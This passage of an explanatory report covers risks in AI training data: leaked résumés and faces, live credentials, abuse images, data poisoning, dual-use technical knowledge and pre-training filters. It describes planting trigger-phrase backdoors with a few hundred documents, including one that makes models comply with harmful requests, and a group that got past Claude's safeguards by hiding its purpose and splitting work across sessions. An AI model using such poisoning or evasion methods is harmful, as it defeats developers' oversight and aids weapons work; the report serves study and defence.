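The researchers counted résumés most carefully. A keyword search found 3,770 possible résumés, and 3,634 could still be downloaded. Removing pictures that were illegible, clearly fake or not résumés at all left 805. The researchers then searched for the people online and confirmed 168 by matching at least three details, such as a job title, a city and a graduation year. Scaling up a thousandfold and allowing for sampling error gives an estimate of 136,000 to 200,000 such résumés in the full set. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers searched only in English and left out anyone without a public profile. Some résumés disclosed disabilities,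 criminal records or the birth dates of the applicants' children.

CommonPool's curators tried to protect people by using an automatic tool to blur faces. Hong and colleagues tested the tool by running a second face detector on 100,000 images. It found faces in 1,445 images where the curators' tool had found none. The researchers checked these images by hand and confirmed that 854 showed real people, while the rest were drawings or mistakes. This implies that the full set contains at least 100 million images with unblurred faces. Most of these faces are very small, so many of the people would be hard to recognise. But anyone who downloads CommonPool can switch off the blurring, and the published coordinates of each detected face make it easy to extract the faces.

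Hong and colleagues did not test whether any model repeats these documents. But a model could, since they cite research that recovered over a thousand training images from image generators. They also cite a finding that removing some personal information from training data can lead a model to memorise more of what remains, so a filter that catches most phone numbers may leave the rest more exposed.

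People can ask to have their data removed from a training set, but first they have to discover that it is there. One person found their leaked medical records in LAION-5B, an older set of image links, and asked for help. One of the dataset's makers replied that the website hosting the pictures was responsible.

### Working passwords in Common Crawl

Truffle Security, a company that makes software for finding leaked passwords, scanned the December 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl, which covers 2.67 billion pages. *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) reports that the scan found 11,908 different login credentials that still worked. Many were API keys, the codes that programs use to log in to online services. The scanner tried each credential with the service it belonged to and counted it only if the login succeeded.

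The title is misleading about DeepSeek because Truffle Security scanned the raw Common Crawl snapshot, and nobody outside DeepSeek knows which of these pages its filters removed.

About 2.76 million pages, or one in a thousand, contained at least one working credential. Most of the credentials appeared on more than one page, and one key appeared 57,029 times. *Beyond the Black Box* cites a finding that models memorise simple, predictable text more easily. Keys look random, so one that appears only once is probably hard to memorise. Repeating it tens of thousands of times makes memorisation more likely, unless deduplication removes most of the copies.

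Leon was more concerned that models would learn to write insecure code. Programmers had typed these keys directly into the code of public web pages, where any visitor could read them, and a model trained on many such examples may do the same. Keys that no longer work have the same effect on training, but the scan did not count them.

Unlike a home address, a leaked key can easily be cancelled, which makes it useless even if a model repeats it exactly. Truffle Security could not contact about 12,000 website owners, so it went to the services whose customers were most affected, and together they replaced or cancelled several thousand keys.

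### Abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B, which the nonprofit LAION released in 2022, lists links to about 5 billion web images, with their captions. Developers used it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the links led to child sexual abuse material. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports 3,226 suspected images, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008.

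The researchers checked the images without looking at them, mainly by using tools such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. PhotoDNA reduces a picture to a short fingerprint, or hash, and compares it with the hashes of known abuse images. Small changes to a picture, such as resizing, barely alter this kind of hash. The counts are minimums because the method cannot recognise an image that no child-protection organisation has catalogued, and because the team checked only part of the dataset, as SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) points out.

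LAION had said it used "rigorous filters to detect and remove illegal content" before releasing its datasets, according to Fortune (2023). It withdrew LAION-5B immediately. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024) reports that thousands of links had been removed.

The new version protects people who download it from now on, but it doesn't affect copies of the old list or models developers had already trained. The Stanford team noted that such a dataset is hard to clean because no central authority hosts the images.

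Removing every abuse image might also not stop a model from producing new ones. Before the Stanford report, researchers thought image generators produced them by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and ordinary photos of children, according to Fortune (2023). A model trained on both could presumably still do so. The case for removing the abuse images is strong anyway, because each further copy harms the child in it again.

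### What developers report finding in their own data

American companies must report suspected child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). In 2025 NCMEC received 1.5 million reports with some connection to generative AI, up from 67,000 in 2024, according to its page *Generative AI (GAI)*. About 1.1 million came from Amazon's AI division. Many people took the increase as evidence that AI-generated abuse images were flooding the internet.

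Amazon, however, said it had been scanning training data and that none of its reports concerned AI-generated images, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a Bloomberg story. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, the legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn partly blames NCMEC's reporting form for the confusion. The form had a single "Generative AI" box, which companies ticked both for images their users had generated and for images in their training data.

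Amazon has since had people review the material and says that 99.60% of its 1,098,047 reports about training data were false positives. It confirmed 4,376 items and retracted the rest. It says that before training it removed everything its software had flagged, and that it knows of no case in which its models produced such images.

The software may still have been right about nearly every image it checked. Amazon says it scanned billions of items. If the number was 5 billion, the software wrongly flagged about one innocent item in 4,600. Abuse images are so rare in such a collection that even this low error rate produces hundreds of false alarms for every real find. Amazon had deliberately chosen a loose setting for matching hashes, which catches more altered copies of abuse images but also flags more innocent ones.

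At first, even the correct reports were of little use to investigators because they did not show where the images came from. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* reports that Amazon said it had warned NCMEC of this in 2024. Amazon has since supplied the web addresses of the confirmed images, and NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* describes significant improvements in its reporting in early 2026.

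It is less clear what other developers have found. In January 2026, an NCMEC official told Bloomberg that the other companies had together made only "a handful of reports" about training data. Two months later, NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) gave the 2025 total as more than 12,000, excluding Amazon's. NCMEC has not explained the difference. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg they had found and reported suspected material. Anthropic said it scans its training data but has not reported any material from it. Meta said it scans too but did not say whether it had found any.

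Scanning for known illegal images takes few resources, and by the end of 2025 NCMEC was sharing 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies. A developer that trains on web images has little excuse for skipping this step.

### How a corpus can change after someone has checked it

All the material described so far got into training sets by accident, whereas data poisoning is deliberate. Poisoning is easier when developers don't control the pages they train on.

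LAION-5B and CommonPool are lists of links, so the data a developer gets depends on when they download it. Every link in CommonPool worked when its curators built it in March 2023, but when Hong and colleagues tried the small version two years later, 21.4% of the links failed. Over a third of the failed links were dead, and for 19% the website refused access.

The failed links show how much can change in two years, although a missing picture cannot mislead a model. A website's owner can also replace a picture at any time, and so can anyone who later takes over the address. If that happens after the curators have inspected the original, later users train on a picture that nobody has checked.

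The defence is to publish a content hash with each link. This kind of hash is meant to change completely if even one pixel changes, unlike the fingerprints that PhotoDNA uses. Users hash each file they download and discard it if the result doesn't match the published hash. They also lose pictures that a website has only compressed again, so the dataset shrinks faster. The check doesn't catch files that were already harmful when the curators recorded their hashes.

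Curators could avoid the problem by distributing the pictures themselves, but then a résumé that someone deleted from a website would still be in every later download. If curators distribute links and content hashes instead, later downloads omit deleted pictures, and replaced pictures fail the hash check. That seems better for personal images, although it doesn't remove copies that people already have.

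### Sources that anyone can edit

Developers value Wikipedia for its quality, but almost anyone can edit it. Although its editors eventually correct most vandalism, a copy of the site preserves each page as it was when copied, so an edit that was online only briefly can stay in a training set for years.

Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2023 that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens in this way, though nobody has claimed that this has happened. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites the estimate and adds that the altered tokens would make up about 0.27% of Dolma, an open corpus typical of those used for language models.

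A developer can reduce the risk by taking only versions of a page that editors have had time to review, which makes the text a little less current. Forums and code-sharing sites are harder to protect because they often have no editors who check every post.

### The 250-document experiment

Until recently, researchers usually assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain share of the corpus, such as 0.1%. This would make large models safer, since the attacker would have to plant more text in a larger corpus. Souly and colleagues, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether an attack's success depends on the share of planted documents or on their number.

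The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the data to try to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger phrase. The intended behaviour, writing gibberish, was harmless. With three runs of each combination, they trained 72 models.

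The researchers considered the attack successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. A perplexity of 200 means that the text is as hard to predict as if each token came from 200 equally likely options. The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200.

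| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in the 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much ordinary text as the smallest, but the extra text did not weaken the effect. One reason may be that larger models learn more from each example. Another, presumably, is that ordinary text almost never contains the trigger phrase, so training on more of it does not undo the learned response.

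The researchers then continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters to see whether a different trigger could make it switch from English to German. Success again depended mainly on the number of planted examples.

Souly and colleagues also tried a more harmful attack, fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests if a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. For Llama, the attack needed about as many planted examples among 100,000 ordinary ones as among 1,000. But an attacker would have to plant them in the fine-tuning data, which is much smaller than a web corpus, so developers can check it more closely. The researchers note that developers often buy such data from outside contractors, and that few people have studied how easily someone could tamper with it there.

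### What 250 documents would not necessarily do

The researchers state that they did not demonstrate a complete attack. News of the result can make it sound as if 250 web pages are enough to corrupt any chatbot, but the researchers claim much less than that.

The researchers put the planted documents directly into the training data. In a real attack, a crawler would first have to collect the documents, which would then have to survive filtering and deduplication. Pages of random text would probably score badly on quality filters. An attacker might therefore need to publish far more than 250 pages, though nobody can say how many without knowing the developer's filters.

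The models trained from scratch also never had the safety training that turns a base model into a chatbot, and earlier studies disagree about whether a backdoor would survive it. In the language-switching experiment, further training on ordinary text gradually weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the planted examples had been mixed in.

Producing gibberish is also a very simple behaviour. Souly and colleagues leave open whether a more complex one, such as an agent carrying out a harmful task only in certain circumstances, would take more documents. The experiment does not show that 250 documents could change a model's answers about an ordinary subject, either. A false claim about the boiling point of water would have to outweigh thousands of correct pages, whereas a made-up trigger phrase appears almost nowhere else in the training data.

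The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters and 260 billion training tokens. Leading models are up to a hundred times larger and train on over a hundred times as much text. The number of planted documents needed hardly changed across the sizes tested, so it may stay low for larger models, but that is an extrapolation.

Despite these limits, the experiment suggests that a huge corpus isn't safe just because an attacker's share of it is tiny. Developers should plan for attacks that use a few hundred documents.

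### Finding planted documents

Finding 250 planted documents among billions is difficult. Deduplication removes them only if they resemble each other, and a blocklist excludes only websites that someone already distrusts. Abuse images can be compared with a list of known examples, but no such list exists for planted documents. Some attacks may leave even less to find. Souly and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Bouaziz and colleagues taught a model to give certain responses to certain prompts, although neither the prompts nor the responses appeared in its training data.

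Relying on trusted sources is a better defence. A developer can give more weight to publishers with a known record, keep a fixed copy of what it took from them, and treat pages of unknown origin with more suspicion. The main drawback is less variety, because a list of approved publishers would exclude even more forum writing than quality filters do. A trusted site can also be hacked or sold.

Souly and colleagues point out that the defender has one advantage, because the attacker has to choose the documents first and the developer can then inspect both the corpus and the finished model. Ordinary tests will usually miss a backdoor because they don't contain the trigger phrase, so researchers are working on ways to elicit hidden behaviour without knowing it. If they find a backdoor, a complete record of the corpus would let the developer trace the behaviour to the pages that caused it and remove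 them before training the next model.

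## What models gain from engineering, chemical and biological material

Most of the dangerous knowledge in a corpus probably comes from legitimate technical documents rather than planted ones. People disagree about how much a model trained on such documents helps someone who wants to cause harm, partly because researchers had little experimental evidence until recently.

### Technical sources

Research papers are easy to add in bulk, as was done with medical papers in The Pile. A paper explains why something works and roughly how the researchers did it, though often too briefly for another laboratory to repeat the work without help. Patents are supposed to be more detailed, because an inventor gets a temporary monopoly in exchange for a description that would let a specialist reproduce the invention. Patent offices publish these descriptions for free.

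Manuals, standards and accident reports often circulate as PDFs, which many web pipelines skipped or handled badly. Developers have begun to fix this, and in 2025 Hugging Face released FinePDFs, a corpus of about 3 trillion tokens taken only from PDFs. Manufacturers post manuals for their customers, so crawlers collect plenty of them. Standards are probably scarcer because standards bodies sell many of them.

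Toxicity tables come from regulators' databases and safety data sheets. They list how much of a substance harms an animal or a person, so that employers can set exposure limits and doctors can treat poisonings. The usual cleaning rules would drop many of these tables, as they would the accident report's page of pressure readings, but textbooks repeat many of the numbers in prose.

### Recall, combination, troubleshooting and software

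A model trained on engineering, chemical and biological material can recall facts, such as the temperature at which a solvent catches fire. A search engine can find such facts nearly as well, so recall alone gives users little extra capability.

Facts from several documents are more useful when combined. For example, a safety agency's report explains why a relief valve failed, the manufacturer's manual gives the conditions the valve was designed for, and a trade magazine names other buyers. An inspector could use all three to decide which plants to visit first, but someone who wanted to cause harm could identify the same plants.

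It is hard to test whether a model can combine facts, because it may have seen the answer in training. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes an experiment that checked for this. Researchers gave six models a week of anonymised Twitter posts from each of 1,697 people, along with a restricted search tool, and asked where each person lived. They also tested the models with only the pseudonyms of 185 people, from which a model that had memorised the dataset could still have answered. No model did better with the pseudonyms alone than it would have by always guessing New York, so the answers in the main test presumably came from the posts.

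At least one model placed 135 of the people (8%) within a kilometre of home. Most of these had mentioned a street, a hall of residence or a local venue. For 17, the only clues were details such as dialect, transit lines and sports teams, none of which would identify a home by itself. Anthropic attributes most of the placements for another 23 to luck.

Specialists learn much of their troubleshooting from colleagues, because papers seldom describe failed attempts. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, measures the ability to troubleshoot practical problems in virology. OpenAI's o3 scored about twice as high as the average expert virologist, even though the experts answered questions chosen to match their specialities.

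All these abilities produce text that a person then has to act on, but software written by a model can do the work itself, and a tester can run it to see whether it works. Anthropic's researchers had models write flight software for a simulated drone and revise it after seeing the results of each test flight. Against a parked, brightly coloured vehicle, Claude Opus 5 hit the target on 80% of flights, while Kimi K3, an open-weight model, managed 15%. Across all nine settings, the figures fell to 20% and 1.6%. No model could reliably hit a target that was camouflaged or taking evasive action, and real hardware would add further problems.

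A model presumably doesn't need documents about weapons to learn how to follow an object with a camera and steer towards it, because robotics courses and hobbyists' code teach the same methods. Removing every weapons manual from a corpus might therefore reduce this ability only slightly.

### An argument in four premises

The case for treating public technical material as dangerous runs roughly as follows:

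1. The facts needed to cause serious harm are mostly public.
2. Finding the right facts and putting them together used to take an expert.
3. A model does this cheaply for anyone who asks.
4. Some of those people would act on the result.

If all four premises hold, a model can be dangerous even though no single document in its corpus is. But the argument also needs a fifth premise, which people often leave unstated: someone who has the information must be able to carry out the remaining steps.

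The first premise holds better in some fields than in others. Governments have kept parts of nuclear weapon design secret since the 1940s, whereas biologists publish most of their methods. Public material also contains mistakes, and a novice who finds two contradictory instructions may not be able to tell which is right.

AI companies often defend their models by saying that the information they provide is already public. In January 2025 a soldier blew up a truck outside a Las Vegas hotel after asking ChatGPT questions about explosives. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given him publicly available information, along with warnings. An early experiment, reported by the think tank RAND in 2024, supports this defence. Teams planned imaginary biological attacks using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Experts found no significant difference in how workable the two groups'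 plans were, and RAND concluded that the models' worrying answers generally mirrored what was already online.

The reply that the information is already public is good when a user wants a single fact. It is weaker when the user needs twenty facts from different places and does not know which twenty, because the facts may all be public while the useful selection of them is not.

There is reasonable evidence that models make such selection cheaper. Anthropic argues that cost, more than secrecy, protects many people and facilities from anyone trying to locate them. Plenty of data about them is free or cheap, but paying analysts to search and compare it has been expensive. In another of its tests, models had to work out which accounts in a set of simulated social media posts belonged to the same person. A typical set contained about 37,000 words, which would take a person two and a half hours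 just to read. Claude Mythos Preview read and analysed it in about 11 minutes. Because the posts were artificial, the test is better evidence of time saved than of a model's accuracy with real people.

### Harmless facts that are sensitive together

The American government has long treated some collections of information as more sensitive than their parts. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship that meets the ordinary standard for classification and is not revealed by the separate items.

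The best-known court case on the subject is *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to publish an article by the freelance journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government admitted that some of the information was public, but argued that it could still suppress such information if drawing it together would cause immediate and irreparable harm. The magazine replied that any diligent reader could find the same material. Judge Robert Warren sided with the government and temporarily banned publication.

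Warren also found concepts in the article that he could not find in public sources, so the ruling is only a partial test of the compilation argument. But he added that assembling even the public parts had taken skill. Morland had to recognise what was relevant, ask the right questions and make the right guesses.

Warren worried that the article might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb faster by avoiding dead ends. He gave the example of French physicists in the late 1930s who left an elementary step out of their account of the nuclear chain reaction. The idea was so new that for about a year no other physicist noticed. But he also wrote that "one does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," because it takes a large industry and a group of talented scientists.

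A person or group that already has a laboratory and some training could save months by learning early from a model that an approach won't work. This kind of help seems more plausible than the usual picture of a chatbot handing over a recipe.

Parts of the case also support the other side. Morland was a persistent amateur, a journalist and activist rather than a weapons scientist, and he managed it without a computer. The second premise is therefore too strong if "expert" means someone with professional training. The ban also did not last. The defendants went back to the Wisconsin court to argue that "the secret is out", and the government dropped the case after others had published similar information. *The Progressive* then printed the article. If one person can assemble something from public sources, others can too, so keeping it out of one place only delays its spread. Warren thought that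 such a delay could matter a great deal with weapons of this kind.

Neither precedent applies directly to a training corpus. The executive order covers only information that the American government owns, produces or controls, and it forbids officials to classify basic research that isn't clearly related to national security. A corpus is also harder to police than Morland's article. Morland chose and arranged his facts, so a judge could read the result. The relevant facts in a corpus are scattered among billions of documents, and the model combines them only when somebody asks, so a reviewer who read every page might never find the dangerous combination.

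### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Sceptics most often attack the unstated fifth premise. Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge that people pick up by doing or watching, such as how to keep a sample free of contamination. If a lack of that knowledge is the real obstacle, a model that supplies information won't remove it.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that studied CommonPool, tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant kinds of laboratory work. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. The participants received four hours of training in how to use language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 of them to work with models and the internet, and 76 to work with the internet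 alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

The participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that is not known to cause disease. The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions, and participants had to choose materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

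Four people with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five people without (6.6%). This result is much too uncertain to show that models don't help. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about two and a half.

The interval is so wide because almost everyone failed. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Given the rate they saw in the internet group, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

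The researchers therefore pooled all five tasks in one statistical model, which allowed for differences in difficulty between tasks and in skill between people. They estimated that access to language models makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less confidence than a planned one. Multiplying 1.4 by itself for every step of a longer project would also be a mistake, since the estimated ratio for completing the core sequence, from the same statistical model, is only 1.32.

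The group with models also did better on more detailed measurements. Its members got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they finished about six days earlier on average. The difference in success rates just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but met it when the researchers counted only people who had attended nearly every session.

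### What held the novices back

Some of the results support the case for tacit knowledge. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, perhaps because a video can show what a healthy sample looks like. People who used the models more did not do noticeably better at growing cells. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to see them as less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

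Other results fit it less well. The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. Far fewer people succeeded at assembling DNA, which depends more on analysing sequences and choosing the right materials, and the models often got these wrong. People with models asked for materials sooner than the others, but were about equally likely to ask for the correct ones.

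Bad information was therefore at least part of what stopped the novices, and better models could correct it. Hong and colleagues mention that specialised biology systems released since the trial make far fewer such errors. The general-purpose models they tested are now more than a year old, and nobody appears to have published a similar trial with newer ones.

The trial could overstate or understate the risk of real attacks. It supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and participants never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks and practise using the models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board. Hong and colleagues say funders were consulted on parts of the design but had no authority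 over it.

### Skilled users and the September 2026 report

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes users who, unlike novices, already had training, equipment and often an employer. It covers accounts that Anthropic banned or investigated between December 2025 and August 2026, including six cases involving conventional weapons.

In four of the six cases, people used Claude to develop weapons software or write weapon specifications. A group in northern Yemen worked on guidance software for rockets and missiles, giving several copies of Claude different jobs, such as writing and reviewing code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but the group hid its purpose and spread the work across separate sessions. It test-fired a guided rocket, which apparently failed, and came back to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic has no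 evidence that the group fielded a working weapon.

In another case, Russian freelancers built software for a swarm of attack drones, tested it in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards. Two Chinese cases involved a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to intercept torpedoes and a set of programs for planning attacks on air defences.

The other two cases are closer to the compilation argument. A Russian buyer had Claude find suppliers and draft enquiries for goods with both civilian and military uses, and Anthropic notes that each request looked mundane by itself. A Chinese user who claimed to lead a team of defence writers gathered public information about a foreign microwave weapon, had Claude compile a 23-page report, and tried to work out which company supplied a particular component.

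These cases are fairly strong evidence for the fourth premise, that some users would act. They are weaker evidence for the third, because Anthropic notes that the people developing weapons already had expertise in their hardware and access to it. Claude seems to have done the work of extra programmers and clerks, which is a real advantage but different from turning a novice into an engineer. Anthropic has limited evidence of what happened outside its service, so it can rarely show how far a project got or how it would have gone without Claude.

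The same report describes five biological cases, all involving working scientists. Anthropic withholds their names, institutions and countries, and does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. In one case, its classifiers blocked a grant application for research that could make a virus spread more easily. The platform that had relayed the request later sent such requests to another company's model. In another, a researcher planned experiments on a dangerous virus over several weeks, but safeguards on the stronger models left only Anthropic's weakest ones available. Anthropic estimates that this researcher mostly got clerical help with analysing data and planning studies.

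In a third case, Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application in about an hour, including the hypothesis, experimental design and statistics. The proposed research aimed to weaken a virus by deleting a gene that helps it evade the immune system. The classifiers did not block the work, although knowing which gene this is would be equally useful to someone who wants to keep the virus strong.

Anthropic also looked at 30 days of use associated with institutions of states it considers adversaries. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

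Some outside reactions have gone further than the evidence. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed Anthropic's report before publication, called the findings "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. He may be right, but Anthropic says only that the work could support weapons development and that it does not see the cases as a sign of imminent biological threats. Readers cannot tell which assessment is right because the details that would identify the research are missing. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, since it argues that companies should offer advanced biological abilities only to approved users.

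None of these cases shows which training documents made the help possible. A model learns to draft a grant application or tune a control program from thousands of ordinary papers and code files. For already skilled users, a model's general competence may matter more than any particular dangerous page in its training data.

### A toxicity score turned round

Data collected to prevent harm can also be used to cause it. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes the standard example, which comes from drug design.

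The researchers' company had software that generated molecules and scored them. It added points if it predicted that a molecule would act on a chosen target in the body, and subtracted points if it predicted that the molecule would be toxic. The toxicity predictions came from a model trained on public data about poisonous effects. Companies need such data to avoid harming patients. For a conference on the misuse of science, the researchers reversed the scoring so that predicted toxicity earned points.

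In less than six hours, the software produced about 40,000 molecules that scored above the threshold the researchers had set. Some were known chemical warfare agents. Others appeared to be new, and the software predicted that some of these would be more toxic than the known agents. The researchers did not make any of the molecules.

Turning a list of predicted poisons into a weapon would still be difficult. The predictions could be wrong, especially for molecules unlike those in the training data, and someone would have to work out how to make a molecule and obtain the ingredients. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence of uplift than it is reputed to be.

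The researchers said the warfare agents were not in their training datasets, so filtering the data for those agents would not have prevented the result. The software had learned a general relationship between a molecule's structure and its effects. Deleting all the toxicity data might have prevented the result, but it would also have left the company with no way to screen out dangerous drugs.

Similarly, in one of the toxin cases in Anthropic's September report, a researcher used Claude to build a catalogue of venom molecules and a program that optimised them, with the stated aim of finding painkillers and other medicines. The catalogue also included molecules that cause paralysis. Anthropic's classifier allowed most of the work by design, because it is meant to keep novices from getting known biological weapons and this was research on new compounds. Anthropic concluded that classifiers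 cannot reliably detect a user's intent in such technical fields.

### When a model knows too little about hazards

Keeping information about hazards out of a model also creates a danger, because the model can't warn people about what it hasn't learned. Someone who asks how to clean a drain may not know that two household products react dangerously together, and a student who describes an experiment may forget to mention ventilation.

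Such mistakes injure people far more often than chemical or biological attacks do. According to *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024), the US Chemical Safety Board's records of accidental releases between April 2020 and July 2024 include 57 deaths and 227 serious injuries. In a survey of graduate researchers at the University of Notre Dame, over 10% of respondents regularly used language models to design experiments or work out their details, and more than 30% had at least moderate trust in the models' suggestions.

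Zhou and colleagues tested 19 models on laboratory safety. The test has 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic scenarios, for which models have to list the hazards or predict what would happen if something went wrong. GPT-4o did best on the text-only multiple-choice questions, scoring up to 86.55%. No model reached 70% on listing hazards.

GPT-4o-mini, a small model, got the best score on that task, 67.85%, but it wrote long answers and so had more chances to name the right hazard. When every model had to list the same number of hazards, the larger GPT-4o overtook it. Models were better at naming common hazards, averaging about 70%, than at recognising how somebody might carry out a procedure wrongly, where they averaged about 53%. They tended to focus on one dramatic risk and overlook others. In one question, GPT-4o had to choose the pair of chemicals whose combined toxicity is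 greater than the sum of their separate effects. It chose two chemicals that both damage the liver, but whose effects only add together.

All the models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may do considerably better. The scores also depend on the experts' lists of hazards, so a sensible answer that isn't on their lists could count as a miss.

Part of the problem was missing knowledge. Written hints raised the multiple-choice accuracy of Vicuna 13B, a small open-weight model, by almost 23 percentage points, but made little difference to the best commercial models, which had presumably already learned the material. Further training on laboratory safety also substantially improved smaller models. Letting a model look up reference material, an alternative to training on it, often made its answers worse.

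A developer who removes hazardous chemistry from a corpus therefore risks removing the warnings too. A classifier that looks for dangerous text may well flag accident reports, toxicity tables and safety manuals, which describe what goes wrong and how badly. Proxy benchmarks, which test harmless knowledge close to the dangerous kind, can show whether a filter has worked but not whether the model still warns people. Researchers could run LabSafety Bench on two models that differ only in whether hazardous material was filtered from their training data, but nobody appears to have published that comparison.

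## How dangerous knowledge is filtered out before training

A developer who wants to keep a subject out of a model first has to decide what the subject includes. Researchers call the subject to be removed the forget domain, and the subjects the model should still know the retain domain. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford tried to remove medicine, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They counted symptoms, drugs, virology and human physiology as medicine, but not public health, psychiatry or pregnancy, though another team could have chosen differently. A developer filtering for chemical hazards would have to decide whether the report on the chemical plant explosion belongs in the forget domain.

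The developer then collects examples of documents from inside and outside the forget domain and trains a classifier to tell them apart. The classifier gives every document in the corpus a score, typically an estimated probability that the document is dangerous, and the developer removes those above a chosen threshold. Finally, the developer trains a model from scratch on the remaining documents and tests its knowledge of both domains.

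Measuring the filter's effect also requires training a second model in the same way on the unfiltered corpus, which makes these experiments expensive. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, did the pretraining for *Deep Ignorance* under a computing contract worth $476,000. Companies could easily afford that, but they have commercial and legal reasons not to publish details of their training data.

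### Why a good classifier removes mostly harmless documents

Suppose a corpus contains 100 million documents and 0.1% of them are dangerous. A classifier recognises 95% of the dangerous documents and wrongly flags only 1% of the harmless ones. The developer then removes

- 95% of 100,000, or 95,000 dangerous documents, and
- 1% of 99,900,000, or 999,000 harmless ones,

and 5,000 dangerous documents stay in the corpus. More than ten harmless documents disappear for every dangerous one, because harmless documents were about a thousand times as common to begin with.

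Recall is the share of the dangerous documents that the classifier catches, here 95%. Precision is the share of the flagged documents that really are dangerous, here 95,000 out of 1,094,000, or 8.7%. Researchers often combine the two in a single number,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.16 in this example. If the developer tested the same classifier on a collection in which half the documents were dangerous, its precision would be 99% and its F1 would be 0.97. A high published F1 therefore says little about how a filter will do on the web, where dangerous documents are rare.

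Losing 1.1% of a corpus matters little by itself, but most of the false alarms will be documents on subjects related to the dangerous knowledge. If the corpus had two million documents on chemistry and biology, and half of the false alarms were among them, the developer would lose a quarter of those documents.

The usual remedy is to send the flagged documents to a slower and more careful classifier. If that one also recognises 95% of the dangerous documents and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones it sees, the developer removes only 49,950 harmless documents. But the number of dangerous documents left in the corpus rises from 5,000 to 9,750. (The real result would probably be worse, because a harmless document that misled one classifier is more likely to mislead another.)

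The documents a filter misses can matter more when they are all of one kind. A model might learn little from a random 5% of the dangerous documents, but a filter that consistently misses lecture transcripts, for example, could leave a whole body of knowledge in the training data.

### A test of nearly dangerous knowledge

Testing directly whether a model knows how to make a weapon would require questions and answers that are dangerous to publish. Many studies of filtering instead use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on harmless but related knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. A team led by Nathaniel Li published it in 2024 and also collected biology papers on related topics, which other researchers can use to build filters.

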